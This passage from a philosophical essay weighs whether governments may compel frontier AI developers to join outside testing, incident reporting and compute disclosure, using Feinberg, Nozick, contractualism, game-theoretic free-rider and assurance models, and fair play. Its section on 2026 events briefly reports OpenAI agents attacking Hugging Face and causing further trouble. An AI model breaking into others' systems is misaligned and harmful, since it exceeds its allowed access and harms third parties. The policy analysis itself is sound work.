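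A frontier model's possible harms and benefits are both very large, so whether compulsion is justified depends heavily on the probability of harm, which nobody knows. Feinberg's rules still allow the state to require a precaution at a much lower risk than would justify a ban, because a developer that has to test its model keeps nearly all the value of its work.

A developer that refuses to join might prefer to hold the state to the "clear and present danger" test. Feinberg, in *Social Philosophy*, treats that test as a corollary of the harm principle and shows how the American Civil Liberties Union used it against the censorship of obscene books. The Union argued that censorship is an evil in itself and that censors will suppress valuable work along with the obscene, so they must first show a clear danger of something worse. The evidence fell far short of that, but the Union would have changed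 its position if better evidence had turned up.

That argument is much weaker against testing. Researchers could study the effects of obscene books without the publishers' help, but most of the evidence about a frontier model is inside the company that built it. A developer may have innocent reasons for keeping evaluators out, so its refusal doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. But if it does refuse, the lack of evidence against the model should count for little in its favor. The Union was also resisting suppression, whereas a test leads to suppression only if the evaluators find something and an official acts on it.

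Feinberg also discussed "accumulative harms", which arise only when many people do the same thing. The exhaust from one car does no noticeable harm, but the exhaust from a million cars can make a city's air dangerous. Banning every car would sacrifice a lot of harmless driving, since the air can absorb some exhaust. Feinberg thought the harm principle allows the state to keep the total below the dangerous level but can't determine who may emit how much. A legislature needs a scheme of permits or standards and some idea of fairness to decide that.

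AI risk fits this pattern only in part. Two dangerous releases carry roughly twice the risk of one, so a developer can claim that its contribution is small but not that it has no effect. The strain on people who defend against misuse fits the pattern better. Hospitals and banks may be able to patch their systems in time if one model with strong hacking skills comes out in a year, but fall behind if ten do. Each developer could then truthfully say that its release alone would have caused no trouble.

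### Nozick on when to prohibit a risky act

A developer that objected to compulsion would probably turn to libertarian philosophy for a defence. The best-known libertarian philosopher is Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) starts from individual rights so strong that he had to argue at length for having a state at all. He described a person's rights as a boundary and asked whether others may cross it without permission if they compensate the person afterwards.

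Nozick thought compensating victims often wasn't enough, partly because of fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke his arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour did well out of it. But if a stranger tells him "I may break your arm in the next month" and promises the same sum, he will spend the month afraid. If a system permits such attacks, everyone living under it will be afraid, including people who are never attacked and so never get paid. Nozick also objected that someone who takes first and pays later keeps the whole gain from the exchange, which he would have to bargain over if he had to ask first. And no payment can make up for some injuries, such as death.

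Forbidding every infringement of a person's rights without their prior consent would go too far. Often nobody can know in advance who the victim will be, and so whose consent to seek. Mining and railways put passers-by at risk, and Nozick noted that the risk may be at least as great as in a forced game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers.

Nozick couldn't find a principled way to decide how small a risk must be before it stops violating anyone's rights. He considered multiplying the probability of a harm by its size and drawing a line at some value. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the line would have to be at a penny's worth of expected harm. If a life is worth $10 million, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, a one-in-a-billion risk of death reaches that line, and driving to work would violate other people's rights.

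Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that this problem affects any theory that gives some reasons infinitely more weight than others. If a right against being killed is absolute and applies to every chance of death, it is absurdly demanding. If it applies only when death is certain, it hardly ever matters. Setting a probability cut-off in between can lead to paradox, since two acts may each be permissible while doing both is not.

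Without a cut-off, Nozick was left with three ways to treat a risky act. Society can prohibit it and punish it even when nobody gets hurt, permit it if the person responsible compensates anyone he harms, or permit it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk. Paying everyone would be fairest where the risk itself wrongs people, but calculating and delivering the payments would be very expensive. Paying only the victims is simpler, but it fails when the victims are dead or the person responsible can't afford it, and no AI company could pay for a million deaths.

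### Whether anyone owes the developer compensation

Nozick was uneasy about prohibiting risky activities because a ban also restricts people who would never have hurt anyone. An epileptic might drive all his life without an accident. Nobody can tell beforehand which epileptics would drive safely, but Nozick asked of such a driver, "why should he bear the full burden of our inability?" He concluded that society may forbid the epileptic to drive but must compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis.

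Nozick called this the principle of compensation. It covers only people whom a prohibition leaves worse off than the normal situation in order to protect others. Driving is a normal part of life, so someone forbidden to drive is at a disadvantage. A manufacturer whose neighbours stop him from using a risky but very profitable process loses money, but the neighbours owe him nothing because he can still make a living in the ways open to everyone else.

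The holdout is much more like the manufacturer than the epileptic. Training frontier models isn't a normal part of anybody's life, and a company that has to test its models can still train and sell them. On Nozick's principle, nobody owes the company compensation for the cost of the tests. His remarks on pollution suggest the same conclusion. He thought airlines should pay to soundproof houses near airports and recover the cost from passengers, because people who benefit from an activity should cover the damage it does to others.

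The government may owe compensation in some cases. If a government laboratory leaks the model weights of a company that was compelled to join, the government should pay for the loss, because the loss has nothing to do with making the company's own product safe. The case for compensation is less clear when a company must report incidents mainly to protect other developers' customers, though writing a report costs so little that compensation would hardly matter.

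A stricter libertarian would say that the neighbours either have a right to stop the manufacturer or don't, and that paying can't give them one. Nozick replied that their right to forbid an act may be conditional on their paying. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick tacitly relied on a weaker conception of rights than the absolute one he needed. Warren concludes that people who believe in natural rights should doubt that any state is justified. A developer can use that position against compulsory testing, but it will then have trouble asking the state to protect its trade secrets.

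### One in ten million

Suppose that releasing a certain model without outside tests exposes each of 300 million people to a one-in-ten-million risk of death. The risk to each person is trivial, but the expected number of deaths is 30. For comparison, Ratoff (2022), in *Self-driving Cars and the Right to Drive*, puts deaths on the world's roads at about 1.35 million a year, which means that the average person runs the same individual risk from traffic roughly every five hours.

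Suppose also that outside tests cost $10 million and would halve the risk. A utilitarian or a government economist would add up the costs and benefits, value the 15 lives saved at $150 million, and require the tests. Someone who believes that a risk violates a person's rights only above a certain level may find that the release violates nobody's rights, because each individual's risk is too low, even though about 30 people will die.

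Contractualists, who follow the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, refuse to add up different people's losses. They ask whether any individual could reasonably reject a rule, and they compare one person's complaint with another's. Before the release, each person can complain only of a tiny risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, halving that risk is worth 50 cents to each person. The developer's cost is $10 million, but a company isn't an individual. If it passes the cost on to 100 million customers, each pays 10 cents, so the complaint about the risk is larger.

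Some contractualists would judge a policy by the complaints people will have once its results are known. A person who dies has a far stronger complaint than a customer who paid 10 cents more because of testing, so on this view the developer must test. The same reasoning would seem to forbid motorways, since someone will sooner or later die on a road that saves millions of people a few minutes each. Judging by the complaints people have beforehand, when each faces only a small risk, avoids this result, but it makes it easier to ignore that somebody will almost certainly die.

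The 30 expected deaths could also take very different forms:

| Form of the risk | Chance that anyone dies | Deaths if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accidents | Almost certain | About 30 |
| One large disaster | 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| A disaster that kills everyone | 1 in 10 million | 300 million |

Each person's risk is the same in all three rows, so the rows are equally bad on a simple sum. But many people would spend more to avoid the last one, because nobody would survive to recover or learn from the mistake. Legislators who regulate frontier developers are mostly concerned about large disasters rather than scattered accidents. A clean record is weak evidence of safety from such disasters, because a company whose every release carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster would still have about a 95 per cent chance of releasing fifty models without one.

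### People who never agreed to the risk

Few libertarians dispute that informed consent can make permissible an act that would otherwise violate someone's rights. A test pilot, for example, agrees to danger in return for pay. The third parties whom a frontier model puts at risk have not consented, and the developer has no practical way to ask them. But if each of them had a veto, one nervous person could stop any new model or any new railway.

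The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that people would accept a system in which everyone may impose ordinary risks on everyone else. For example, we endanger each other by driving, but we both prefer this to staying at home. Nozick observed that a child who dies in traffic never had the chance to impose risks on others. Frontier AI fits Fried's bargain even less well, because a few companies impose the risk and almost everyone else can only bear it.

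Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, starts from this complaint. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he gives everyone a right not to face risks from other people's actions, unless the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A farmer who never uses AI, and whose village would suffer in a pandemic like any other, could ask how he benefits from being exposed to this risk. The developer might point to new medicines and cheaper goods, which could be a good answer if they reach him. But it isn't enough to say that the benefits to the world outweigh the risks, because he may not share in those benefits.

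John Oberdiek, an American philosopher of law, argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that imposing a risk affects people even when no harm follows. Someone who hides a trap on a path has taken away the safe option of walking there, whether or not anyone steps on it. Oberdiek thinks risks need a justification because they narrow people's options in this way. It is less clear what someone loses from a one-in-ten-million risk that he never hears of and would not have acted on. The loss seems real but very small. Hansson's complaint about who gains is stronger here, and a government can more easily address it.

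A more modest right may be enough to justify compulsory testing. Ratoff reads the harm principle as allowing the state to forbid only what violates other people's rights, and he accepts that people have a right not to face unnecessary risks. He calls a risk unnecessary when some alternative would bring the same benefits without it. This right supports laws against drink-driving, since people can get where they're going sober, and rules that require cars to have indicator lights. Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard would go further and ban human drivers once self-driving cars become safer. Ratoff opposes this because he denies that choosing to drive oneself violates anyone's right against significant unnecessary risk.

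A tested model offers nearly everything that an untested one does, so on this account much of the extra danger of skipping tests is unnecessary. A developer that refuses to join can reply that it already tests its models, and that outside testers reduce the risk only if they find something its own team missed. It can also point out that tests take time, so a tested model doesn't bring quite the same benefits. But if any lost benefit, however small, made a danger necessary, the same argument would excuse a drunk driver who saves an hour by not waiting to sober up. A useful definition of unnecessary danger therefore has to allow for some small losses.

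### A rule for careful and careless developers alike

A company that refuses to join may say that it is careful, but a careless company would say the same, and outsiders can't tell the two apart without examining their models or records. The state could wait for a disaster to reveal which companies are careless, but people would already have died. It could inspect only suspicious companies, but most of the grounds for suspicion are in records that the companies keep private. The remaining option is a rule that applies to every company in the class.

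This can make sense even if most developers are careful. To take invented numbers, suppose a careless developer's model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 30,000 people and a careful developer's model has a one-in-a-million chance. Tests again cost $10 million and halve the risk. Testing the careless developer's model prevents 15 expected deaths, worth $150 million. Testing the careful developer's model prevents 0.015 expected deaths, worth $150,000. If the state can't tell the two apart, testing everyone's models is worth the cost as long as more than about one developer in fifteen is careless, so one careless developer is enough when there are only a handful at the frontier.

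The careful company still has a grievance, since in this example it spends $10 million to prevent $150,000 worth of harm. Nozick's epileptic raises the same question. But someone has to bear the burden of the uncertainty. If careful developers don't pay for tests, the danger from careless ones falls on third parties, who neither chose the activity nor profit from it. It is fairer to ask this of developers, who chose the activity and hold most of the evidence that could resolve the doubt.

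Mill similarly wrote that in people's conduct towards one another "general rules should for the most part be observed", so that everyone knows what to expect. Feinberg also accepted such rules where legislators can't tell in advance which cases are dangerous. If each company could judge whether it was careful enough to be exempt, they would all exempt themselves.

A better objection is that companies with good safety records should face lighter requirements, just as careful drivers pay lower insurance premiums. This seems reasonable for reviews of how a company is run. It works less well for tests of a new model, because the record comes from older models that may have been much less capable. The case for compelling careful companies to test also depends on whether the tests can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. If they can't, they burden those companies without making anyone safer.

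### Whether the state could then inspect anyone

If not knowing whether an AI company is doing something dangerous justifies inspecting it, the same reasoning might seem to justify searching every home in the country, since neighbours can't tell whether a man is building a bomb in his basement.

One reason not to search every home for bombs is that bombs in homes are very rare. Imagine 100 million homes, ten of which each contain a bomb that would kill ten people. Searching them all would save 100 lives, worth $1 billion, or $10 per home. Each search would cost more than that in police time alone, and the residents would also lose privacy.

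This answer isn't fully satisfying, because it would permit the searches if bombs became common enough. Most people think a home deserves protection for reasons that don't vary with the number of bombers. People have to live somewhere, and doing so isn't dangerous. It therefore seems right to apply the argument from ignorance only to people who choose an activity that can kill many others, and to inspect only that activity. Under this rule, evaluators could examine the holdout's models but not its founders' private letters.

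The argument would still cover explosives warehouses, nuclear plants and laboratories that handle deadly viruses. Governments already inspect these sites without first showing that a particular operator is careless, so covering them is not a problem for the argument. A harder case for AI law would be a small company that made a dangerous hacking tool with far less than 10^26 operations. The argument would apply to that company too, but the compute threshold would exempt it. If some kinds of very large model turned out to be harmless, the state would also have no good reason to keep testing them.

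Compute disclosure gets particularly strong support from the argument, because officials can't check anybody until they know whom to check.

### The cost of waiting

Critics of precaution argue that its advocates weigh the dangers of acting but overlook the dangers of delay. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle would forbid every course of action, including precaution, because every course carries risks. The objection about delay applies mainly to testing, since filing an incident report or a compute figure doesn't hold up a release.

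Delay can be a serious objection to testing. If a new model would help doctors save 1,200 lives a year, delaying it by a month for outside tests would mean 100 more deaths. If the tests would prevent 15 expected deaths, then on a simple count the state should skip them. Feinberg's rules also support skipping them, because under those rules legislators should accept more risk from more valuable conduct.

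The delay would usually do less harm than that. Doctors would go on using the previous model or a competitor's during the month, so they would lose only the new model's improvements. Evaluators can also start work while the company is still preparing the release, if it gives them access early enough. If they need only three extra days, the delay would cause about 10 deaths at most, and the tests would do more good than harm.

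Some philosophers would question simply adding up harms and benefits. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, holds that preventing and relieving harm seems to matter more than providing comparable, and often even greater, benefits. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, bases a similar priority on people's autonomy and uses it to defend American safety rules that require more precaution than a cost-benefit test would. If they are right, a developer can't justify a risk of death by pointing to the convenience of millions of people who would get a better writing assistant a month sooner.

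The priority of preventing harm over providing benefits is a much weaker reason to hold back a model that cures people. Disease is a harm, and Shiffrin gives relieving harm the same priority as preventing it, so a patient who dies waiting for the model isn't just missing out on a benefit. Perhaps it still matters that the developer would be endangering people by releasing the model and only failing to rescue them by delaying it. But that would be hard to explain to the patient's family if the delay happened because the evaluators were short of staff. A law that requires testing should therefore set the evaluators a deadline and let the developer release the model if they miss it. The clock should start only when the evaluators have what they need, because otherwise a developer could avoid scrutiny by handing over its records slowly.

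## Why voluntary participation falls short

A frontier developer may have a reason to stay out of the shared scheme even if it wants the scheme to exist. Developers do have something to gain from joining, since they would learn from one another's near misses, and a disaster at one company could turn customers and governments against all of them.

A developer may stay out of a shared safety scheme because the others will share their findings anyway, so it can benefit without contributing (the free rider problem). Or it may stay out because it doubts that the others will join and doesn't want to contribute to a scheme that never gets going (the assurance problem). The philosopher John Rawls distinguished the two in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Manolatos (2018), in *Rawlsian Stability and the Hazards of Envy*, recounts that Rawls thought both could undermine even a just society, and that the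 fear of being let down would be strongest where it is dangerous to be the only one following the rules. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which problem developers have, because nobody joins in either case, but the answer affects whether compelling them is justified.

### When staying out pays

Suppose there are five frontier developers, and joining costs each of them the equivalent of $3 million a year in staff time, delay and lost secrecy. Each developer that joins gives all five, itself included, a benefit worth $1 million a year, because they all learn from its incidents and test results. If all five join, each receives $5 million in benefits and pays $3 million, so each gains $2 million. If one refuses, it still receives $4 million in benefits from the others and pays nothing, while each of the other four gains only $1 million.

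A developer that joins gives up 3 and gets back only 1 from its own contribution, so it does better by 2 if it refuses, whatever the others do. If all five reason this way, nobody joins and each ends up with 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A fine of more than 2 makes joining the better choice for a lone refuser. With a fine of 2.5, it would keep only 1.5 by refusing but gain 2 by joining, so it joins and never pays the fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces this solution to the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes and points out that policing also uses up resources. In the example, full participation is worth 10 to the five developers together. If four of them would join out of conscience anyway, the five would gain 8 together without compulsion, and compelling the last one would add only 2. A regulator that spent more than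 2 on compelling it would be wasting money, unless the scheme also protected people outside the industry.

The members could instead try to withhold the benefits from developers that don't contribute. If they shared incident reports only with one another, a developer that refused to join would get 0, so it would prefer to join and get 2. But some of the scheme's benefits are public goods, which people receive whether or not they helped produce them. If shared testing prevents a disaster, every developer keeps the public's trust, including the one that refused to join. And if the members withheld a warning from that developer, third parties would bear much of the danger.

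A developer may also refuse to join because it doesn't think the benefits justify its contribution. According to the review essay *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, the philosopher David Schmidtz called such people "honest holdouts" in *The Limits of Government* (1991). Suppose our careful company values each developer's contribution at only 0.4 because its own tests are so good. With everyone in the scheme, it would receive 2, contribute 3 and lose 1. It finds the other developers' incident summaries useful. It could honestly say it values them at less than 3, but a free rider would say the same.

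### When everyone is waiting for the others

Suppose joining still costs 3, but each developer receives 5 if all five join and nothing if anyone stays out. An agreement to wait for outside tests before releasing models might work a bit like this, if one company releasing early would lead the rest to do the same. When the others join, nobody gains by refusing, since a developer that refuses gets 0 instead of a net 2. But a developer that joins while another stays out loses 3.

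| Other developers that join | Free rider example: gain from joining | Free rider example: gain from refusing | All-or-nothing example: gain from joining | All-or-nothing example: gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

In the all-or-nothing example, a developer should join if it thinks there is a better than 60 per cent chance that all the others will. For that chance to reach 60 per cent when the other four decide independently, each of them has to be about 88 per cent likely to join. Five companies that all want the scheme could therefore fail to set it up because each is only 85 per cent sure that each of the others will join.

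A mandate can give developers the confidence they lack that others will join, because each knows that the others face the same fine. With a fine above 3, joining is the better choice even for a developer that expects everyone else to refuse. A fine of 2 would also help, because joining would then be the better choice for a developer that sees just over a 20 per cent chance that all the others will join.

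However, developers might be able to do this without the state. Schmidtz proposed an assurance contract, which binds its signers only if enough people sign. In the all-or-nothing example, a developer that signs gains 2 if the other four sign and loses nothing if they don't, so it has no reason to refuse. Five companies are few enough to negotiate directly, and they would need the state only to enforce the contract, as it enforces any other.

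The contract works less well against free riders. It could require all five to sign before the scheme goes ahead, leaving a refuser to choose between 2 and 0. But the threat to abandon the scheme isn't believable. Once one developer has refused, the other four can gain 1 each by signing a new contract without it, and the refuser gets its 4 after all. The review essay raises this problem of second attempts. Klosko (1992), in his own review of Schmidtz's book, adds that requiring unanimity gives any refuser enormous leverage, and that someone who really wants the benefit could pretend to be an honest holdout.

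So coercion is easiest to justify when developers would join if they were sure the others would, but these developers are also the most likely to cooperate without it. State compulsion might still be cheaper or quicker, especially if the companies can't agree on terms or don't trust one another to keep them. In the free rider example, coercion is more necessary, but the objection to it is also stronger.

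### Whose wishes a mandate carries out

In the all-or-nothing example, a mandate gives each developer the outcome it most wants. A company may dislike being inspected, but it would rather have all five companies inspected than none. Forcing it to join is therefore a bit like enforcing a contract it would gladly have signed.

A free rider would prefer a mandate on all five developers to no scheme at all, because 2 is better than 0, so it might even lobby for the law. It would most like a mandate on only the other four. The state overrides that preference, which the free rider could satisfy only as long as the others didn't act on the same preference. Many philosophers think free riding is unfair for this reason, and the principle of fair play develops that idea.

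An honest holdout has a stronger complaint, because the mandate leaves it worse off than it would be without the scheme. Schmidtz held that the state must then justify using some people as a means to other people's ends, and that efficiency isn't a sufficient justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the possible reply that if a good is important enough, and people can't reasonably expect to get it without coercion, one person's failure to benefit may not be a reasonable ground for blocking it. But the entry also reports the objection that what counts as reasonable within a group can't bind someone who never wanted to belong to it.

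Mill's harm principle does little to justify compulsion here. A free rider in the example leaves each of the others with 1 less than they could have had, but it takes nothing from them. On the harm-causation reading, withholding a benefit isn't enough to justify a fine. The encyclopedia entry notes that this would also seem to rule out punishing tax evaders, which most people would find hard to accept. One response is to count the harm that would follow if nobody punished free riding, but this shifts the justification away from what any particular evader has done.

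All of this concerns only the developers' own interests, and an arrangement that suits them can still harm third parties. Suppose that outside testing costs each developer 3 and brings it only 0.5, even when all five take part, but that testing each model spares the public damage worth 20. All five developers would prefer not to be tested, so they would have neither a free rider problem nor an assurance problem. Without testing, they would save 12.5 between them, and the public would lose 100.

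Developers might also agree on something that hurts everyone else. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a price war, which is a failure of cooperation among companies but benefits their customers. Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to keep prices high. AI developers could similarly agree on weak tests that make their models look safe.

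A developer's preference for staying out matters much less when a mandate protects third parties, because the state must then justify the mandate by the risk to others rather than by a benefit to the developer. The argument from cooperation still strengthens the case for mandatory incident reporting, since reports help other developers as well as the public.

### What the models of AI competition assume

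The 2019 paper's three authors all worked at OpenAI and wrote when frontier AI was a much smaller business. They imagined two companies that each choose between developing AI responsibly and cutting corners. Each company develops AI responsibly if it expects to gain more that way, given how likely it thinks the other is to do the same. The authors assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage and, for the sake of argument, that companies care only about profit, which they themselves found implausible. Under these assumptions, a company that cuts safety spending to move faster gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

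Askell and colleagues listed five things that make a company more likely to cooperate: confidence that others will cooperate, more to gain from cooperating together, less to lose from cooperating alone, less to gain from exploiting others' cooperation, and more to lose if nobody cooperates. A fine mainly reduces the gain from exploiting others' cooperation. Confidence is enough to solve the all-or-nothing example, but it doesn't help in the free rider example, where a company that is certain the other four will cooperate still does better by refusing.

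Repeated dealings can bring the two cases closer together. If the other developers would abandon the scheme for good after a refusal, a refuser would gain 4 in the first year and nothing afterwards, while a member would gain 2 every year and be ahead from the third year on. Askell and colleagues thought cooperation was generally easier in repeated games. But the other four would have to notice the refusal and give up the 1 they could each still gain without the refuser. A company that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead may also not care about the third year.

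OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes how American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident. The institute inspects plants and shares what it learns among them. Askell and colleagues report that it has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. They suggest that this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear programme and impose penalties. This comparison of two industries is limited evidence that a shared scheme run by companies works better with some compulsion.

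LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, are more hopeful about voluntary schemes. They simulated 100 people who meet in groups of up to 20 and decide whether to follow a set of ethical guidelines. Each person who follows them gives up a fraction of what they have. If too few do, everyone in the group risks losing part of what they have left. Occasionally, one person compares results with another and is more likely to copy the other's choice if it left that person better off. Cooperation was most common when it required giving up little, when groups were small and when people believed that failure would be bad. It was also more common when success required fewer people to take part.

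Suppose that three developers out of five are enough to avert an expected loss of 0.5 to each, and that each developer loses 0.1 by joining. If two have joined, a third gains 0.4 by joining, but a fourth would lose 0.1 for no benefit. The scheme can therefore settle with three members and still succeed despite two free riders. If real safety schemes work like this, the state has less reason to compel the last holdout to join. But nobody knows how many developers are enough, and the important warning might be in the incident log of a developer that hasn't joined.

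LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that voluntary participation may spread cooperation better than specifying who must take part, because willing people can find one another and others then copy their success. This is an argument against a mandate. They also warn that bundling many demands into one agreement may put people off, which is another reason to consider the three duties separately.

But cooperation spreads in the simulation because there are many groups, so failing groups can copy successful ones. Frontier developers are really only one group. Its small size should help, but it has no neighbouring group of frontier developers to imitate. The model also leaves out rewards and punishments, so it can't show that a fine would do worse. And the people in it respond only to what they expect to lose themselves, so a danger to third parties doesn't affect whether they cooperate.

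Badly designed rules can make things worse, though. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The company invests in safety and performance first, the specialist then adds to both, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either or both, with strict penalties.

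Suppose that without any rule the general developer would bring safety to 4 and the specialist would raise it to 6 (the numbers are invented). A rule then requires the specialist to reach 5. Because the specialist must reach 5 wherever the general developer stops, the general developer might stop at 2 and leave the rest to the specialist. The finished product then has a safety level of 5 instead of 6. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will have this effect in a broad class of cases, provided that both companies would have invested in safety and performance without it. The effect can occur when the rule covers only the specialist or covers both companies weakly, but not when it covers only the general developer.

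They also find that suitable minimum standards for both companies can leave both better off than no regulation. The standards work as a commitment device, letting each company invest more in safety without worrying that the other will take advantage. This supports the idea that companies can gain from compulsion, but it doesn't show that rival frontier developers would, because the two companies in the model are business partners and the regulator can measure safety accurately. Frontier AI laws do at least place their duties on the general developer, where a weak rule is least likely to backfire.

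### Promises and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that would pause if its rivals did might make this change, but so might one that would use a rival's pause to get ahead.

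In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. His call for common restraint is consistent with an assurance problem, but it is weak evidence by itself because a free rider would also want everyone else to slow down.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). This is roughly what should happen if the main obstacle is that companies lack confidence in one another. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that the industry had no need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed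 Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If he meant it, Meta's position was closer to sincere disagreement on that question, and assurances that other companies would take part would not change it.

Later that month six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. In the all-or-nothing example, a public signature could still help, because it might raise each company's confidence from 85 to 90 per cent, which would be enough. In the free rider example, a signature changes nothing, because a company that signs and then does nothing still comes out 2 ahead.

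The best evidence against compulsion is that developers slowed down without being legally required to. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further trouble with its agents. It then shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

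These pauses must have been expensive, which suggests that competition does not always override caution. A company whose agents break into other people's computers has several reasons to stop, including lawsuits, lost customers and the consciences of its staff. In the terms of the example, a developer will take a precaution that costs it 3 and brings it 4, whatever the others do. Voluntary action should work well for dangers of this kind, as long as the company notices them in time.

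Voluntary participation is less likely to work where most of the benefit goes to someone else. OpenAI's pauses followed problems with its own models, so they don't show whether a company would delay a profitable release to help evaluators improve the tests they run on its rivals' models. A cautious developer could be willing to pause its own releases and still refuse to take part in shared testing, incident reporting or compute disclosure.

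### Whether rivals abroad make the mandate unfair

Suppose a sixth developer works in a country without any such law. The five at home have to join, and each contribution benefits all six developers. The five still gain 2 each compared with having no scheme, while the foreign developer gains 5. They may well resent this, but the mandate leaves them worse off only if the foreign developer uses its exemption to take business worth more than 2 from each of them.

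A foreign rival does much more damage in the all-or-nothing example. The benefit depends on all six developers taking part, but the law can guarantee only five. If the rival stays out, each of the five gives up 3 and gets nothing back. A government can't then claim to be doing what its developers want. It could copy the assurance contract by passing a law that takes effect only once other countries have passed similar ones. Treaties often work this way, coming into force only after enough countries have ratified them.

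Third parties can reasonably say that none of this is their concern. A chemical plant has no right to poison a river at home because plants abroad poison theirs. Still, the state has to show that its rule would reduce the danger. Suppose domestic models carry an expected harm of 6 and foreign ones 4, and testing halves the domestic figure to 3. The rule makes people safer as long as the foreign figure stays below 7. It could rise past that if, perhaps, customers and engineers move to untested foreign companies. Askell and colleagues took this worry seriously, because AI companies can relocate fairly easily and governments might compete to attract them.

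Moving abroad doesn't free a developer from every rule, because the state laws also bind foreign companies with users in those states. But a domestic mandate does little about companies that stay out of the market or release weights from abroad for anyone to download.

It also seems fair for a government to regulate the companies it can reach even though it can't regulate everyone. Governments tax their own residents to pay for research that the whole world uses. But a developer can fairly ask that the rules not give its unregulated rivals an important advantage. Of the three duties, only testing is likely to do that, because a month's delay might matter a good deal in a close race. Foreign competition is therefore mostly an objection to slow tests, and a government that wants to require such tests has a reason to seek the same requirement in other countries.

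## Fair play and what a developer owes for benefits received

Free riding isn't wrong merely because the free rider gains from it. A legislator who wants to fine a free rider for the sake of fairness has to show that the free rider owes something to those who contribute. The usual argument is the principle of fair play, which holds that people who benefit from a just cooperative scheme have a duty to its members to bear a share of the burden.

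### Hart's principle and Rawls's conditions

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle of fair play in 1955, writing that when several people run a joint enterprise according to rules and give up some liberty to do so, they have "a right to a similar submission" from those who have benefited. Hart treated this obligation as separate from promising, so the person who benefits need not have agreed to anything.

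Arneson (2011), in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, describes a valley threatened by bandits. Some farmers organise a rota of sentries, and when a sentry raises the alarm they all take up arms. A farmer who is safer because of them, but won't stand guard when his turn comes, treats them unfairly.

John Rawls gave a longer version in 1964. The scheme has to be just and mutually beneficial, and its benefits must depend on all or nearly all members cooperating. Cooperating must require each person to give up something, if only some freedom. Someone who stops contributing must also still be able to share in the benefits while the others carry on. Rawls thought that under these conditions, anyone who has accepted the benefits has a duty to do his part. Hart had required only that the person had benefited, and much of the later dispute is about that difference.

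Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, thought another of Rawls's conditions was too demanding. Suppose a neighbourhood forbids evening lawn-watering to keep up the water pressure, although half the households could water without lowering it. The rule is wasteful, but a man who waters his lawn while his neighbours hold back still takes advantage of them. If that's right, a developer can't excuse itself by saying that three of the five participants would be enough. Arneson disagrees about a similar case of inefficient water rationing. He thinks it isn't unfair to break a rule when obeying it is a burden and benefits nobody. The two would probably also disagree about a developer that stops sending incident reports because officials never read them.

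Simmons also doubted that the whole scheme has to be just. Rawls may have wanted to protect people from bearing a full share of the burdens for a meagre share of the benefits, but it is simpler to say that each person owes a share of the burdens in proportion to the benefits he receives.

Some requirement of this kind seems necessary for free riding to count as unfair. Cullity (1995) notes in *Moral Free Riding* that free riding in the economist's sense needn't be unfair, for example when the scheme is a cartel. If five bakers agree to keep bread expensive and a sixth benefits from the high prices without keeping to the agreement, the five have no legitimate complaint. Similarly, a developer that refused to join its rivals' pact to use weak tests would owe them nothing.

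Fair play can also explain why free riding is wrong even when it hurts nobody. A passenger who rides a half-empty bus without paying does no harm to the others, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free riding, she wrongly takes a privilege that she relies on others not taking. Fair play might therefore justify compelling a careful developer to share information even when withholding it would harm no one.

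### Nozick's public-address system

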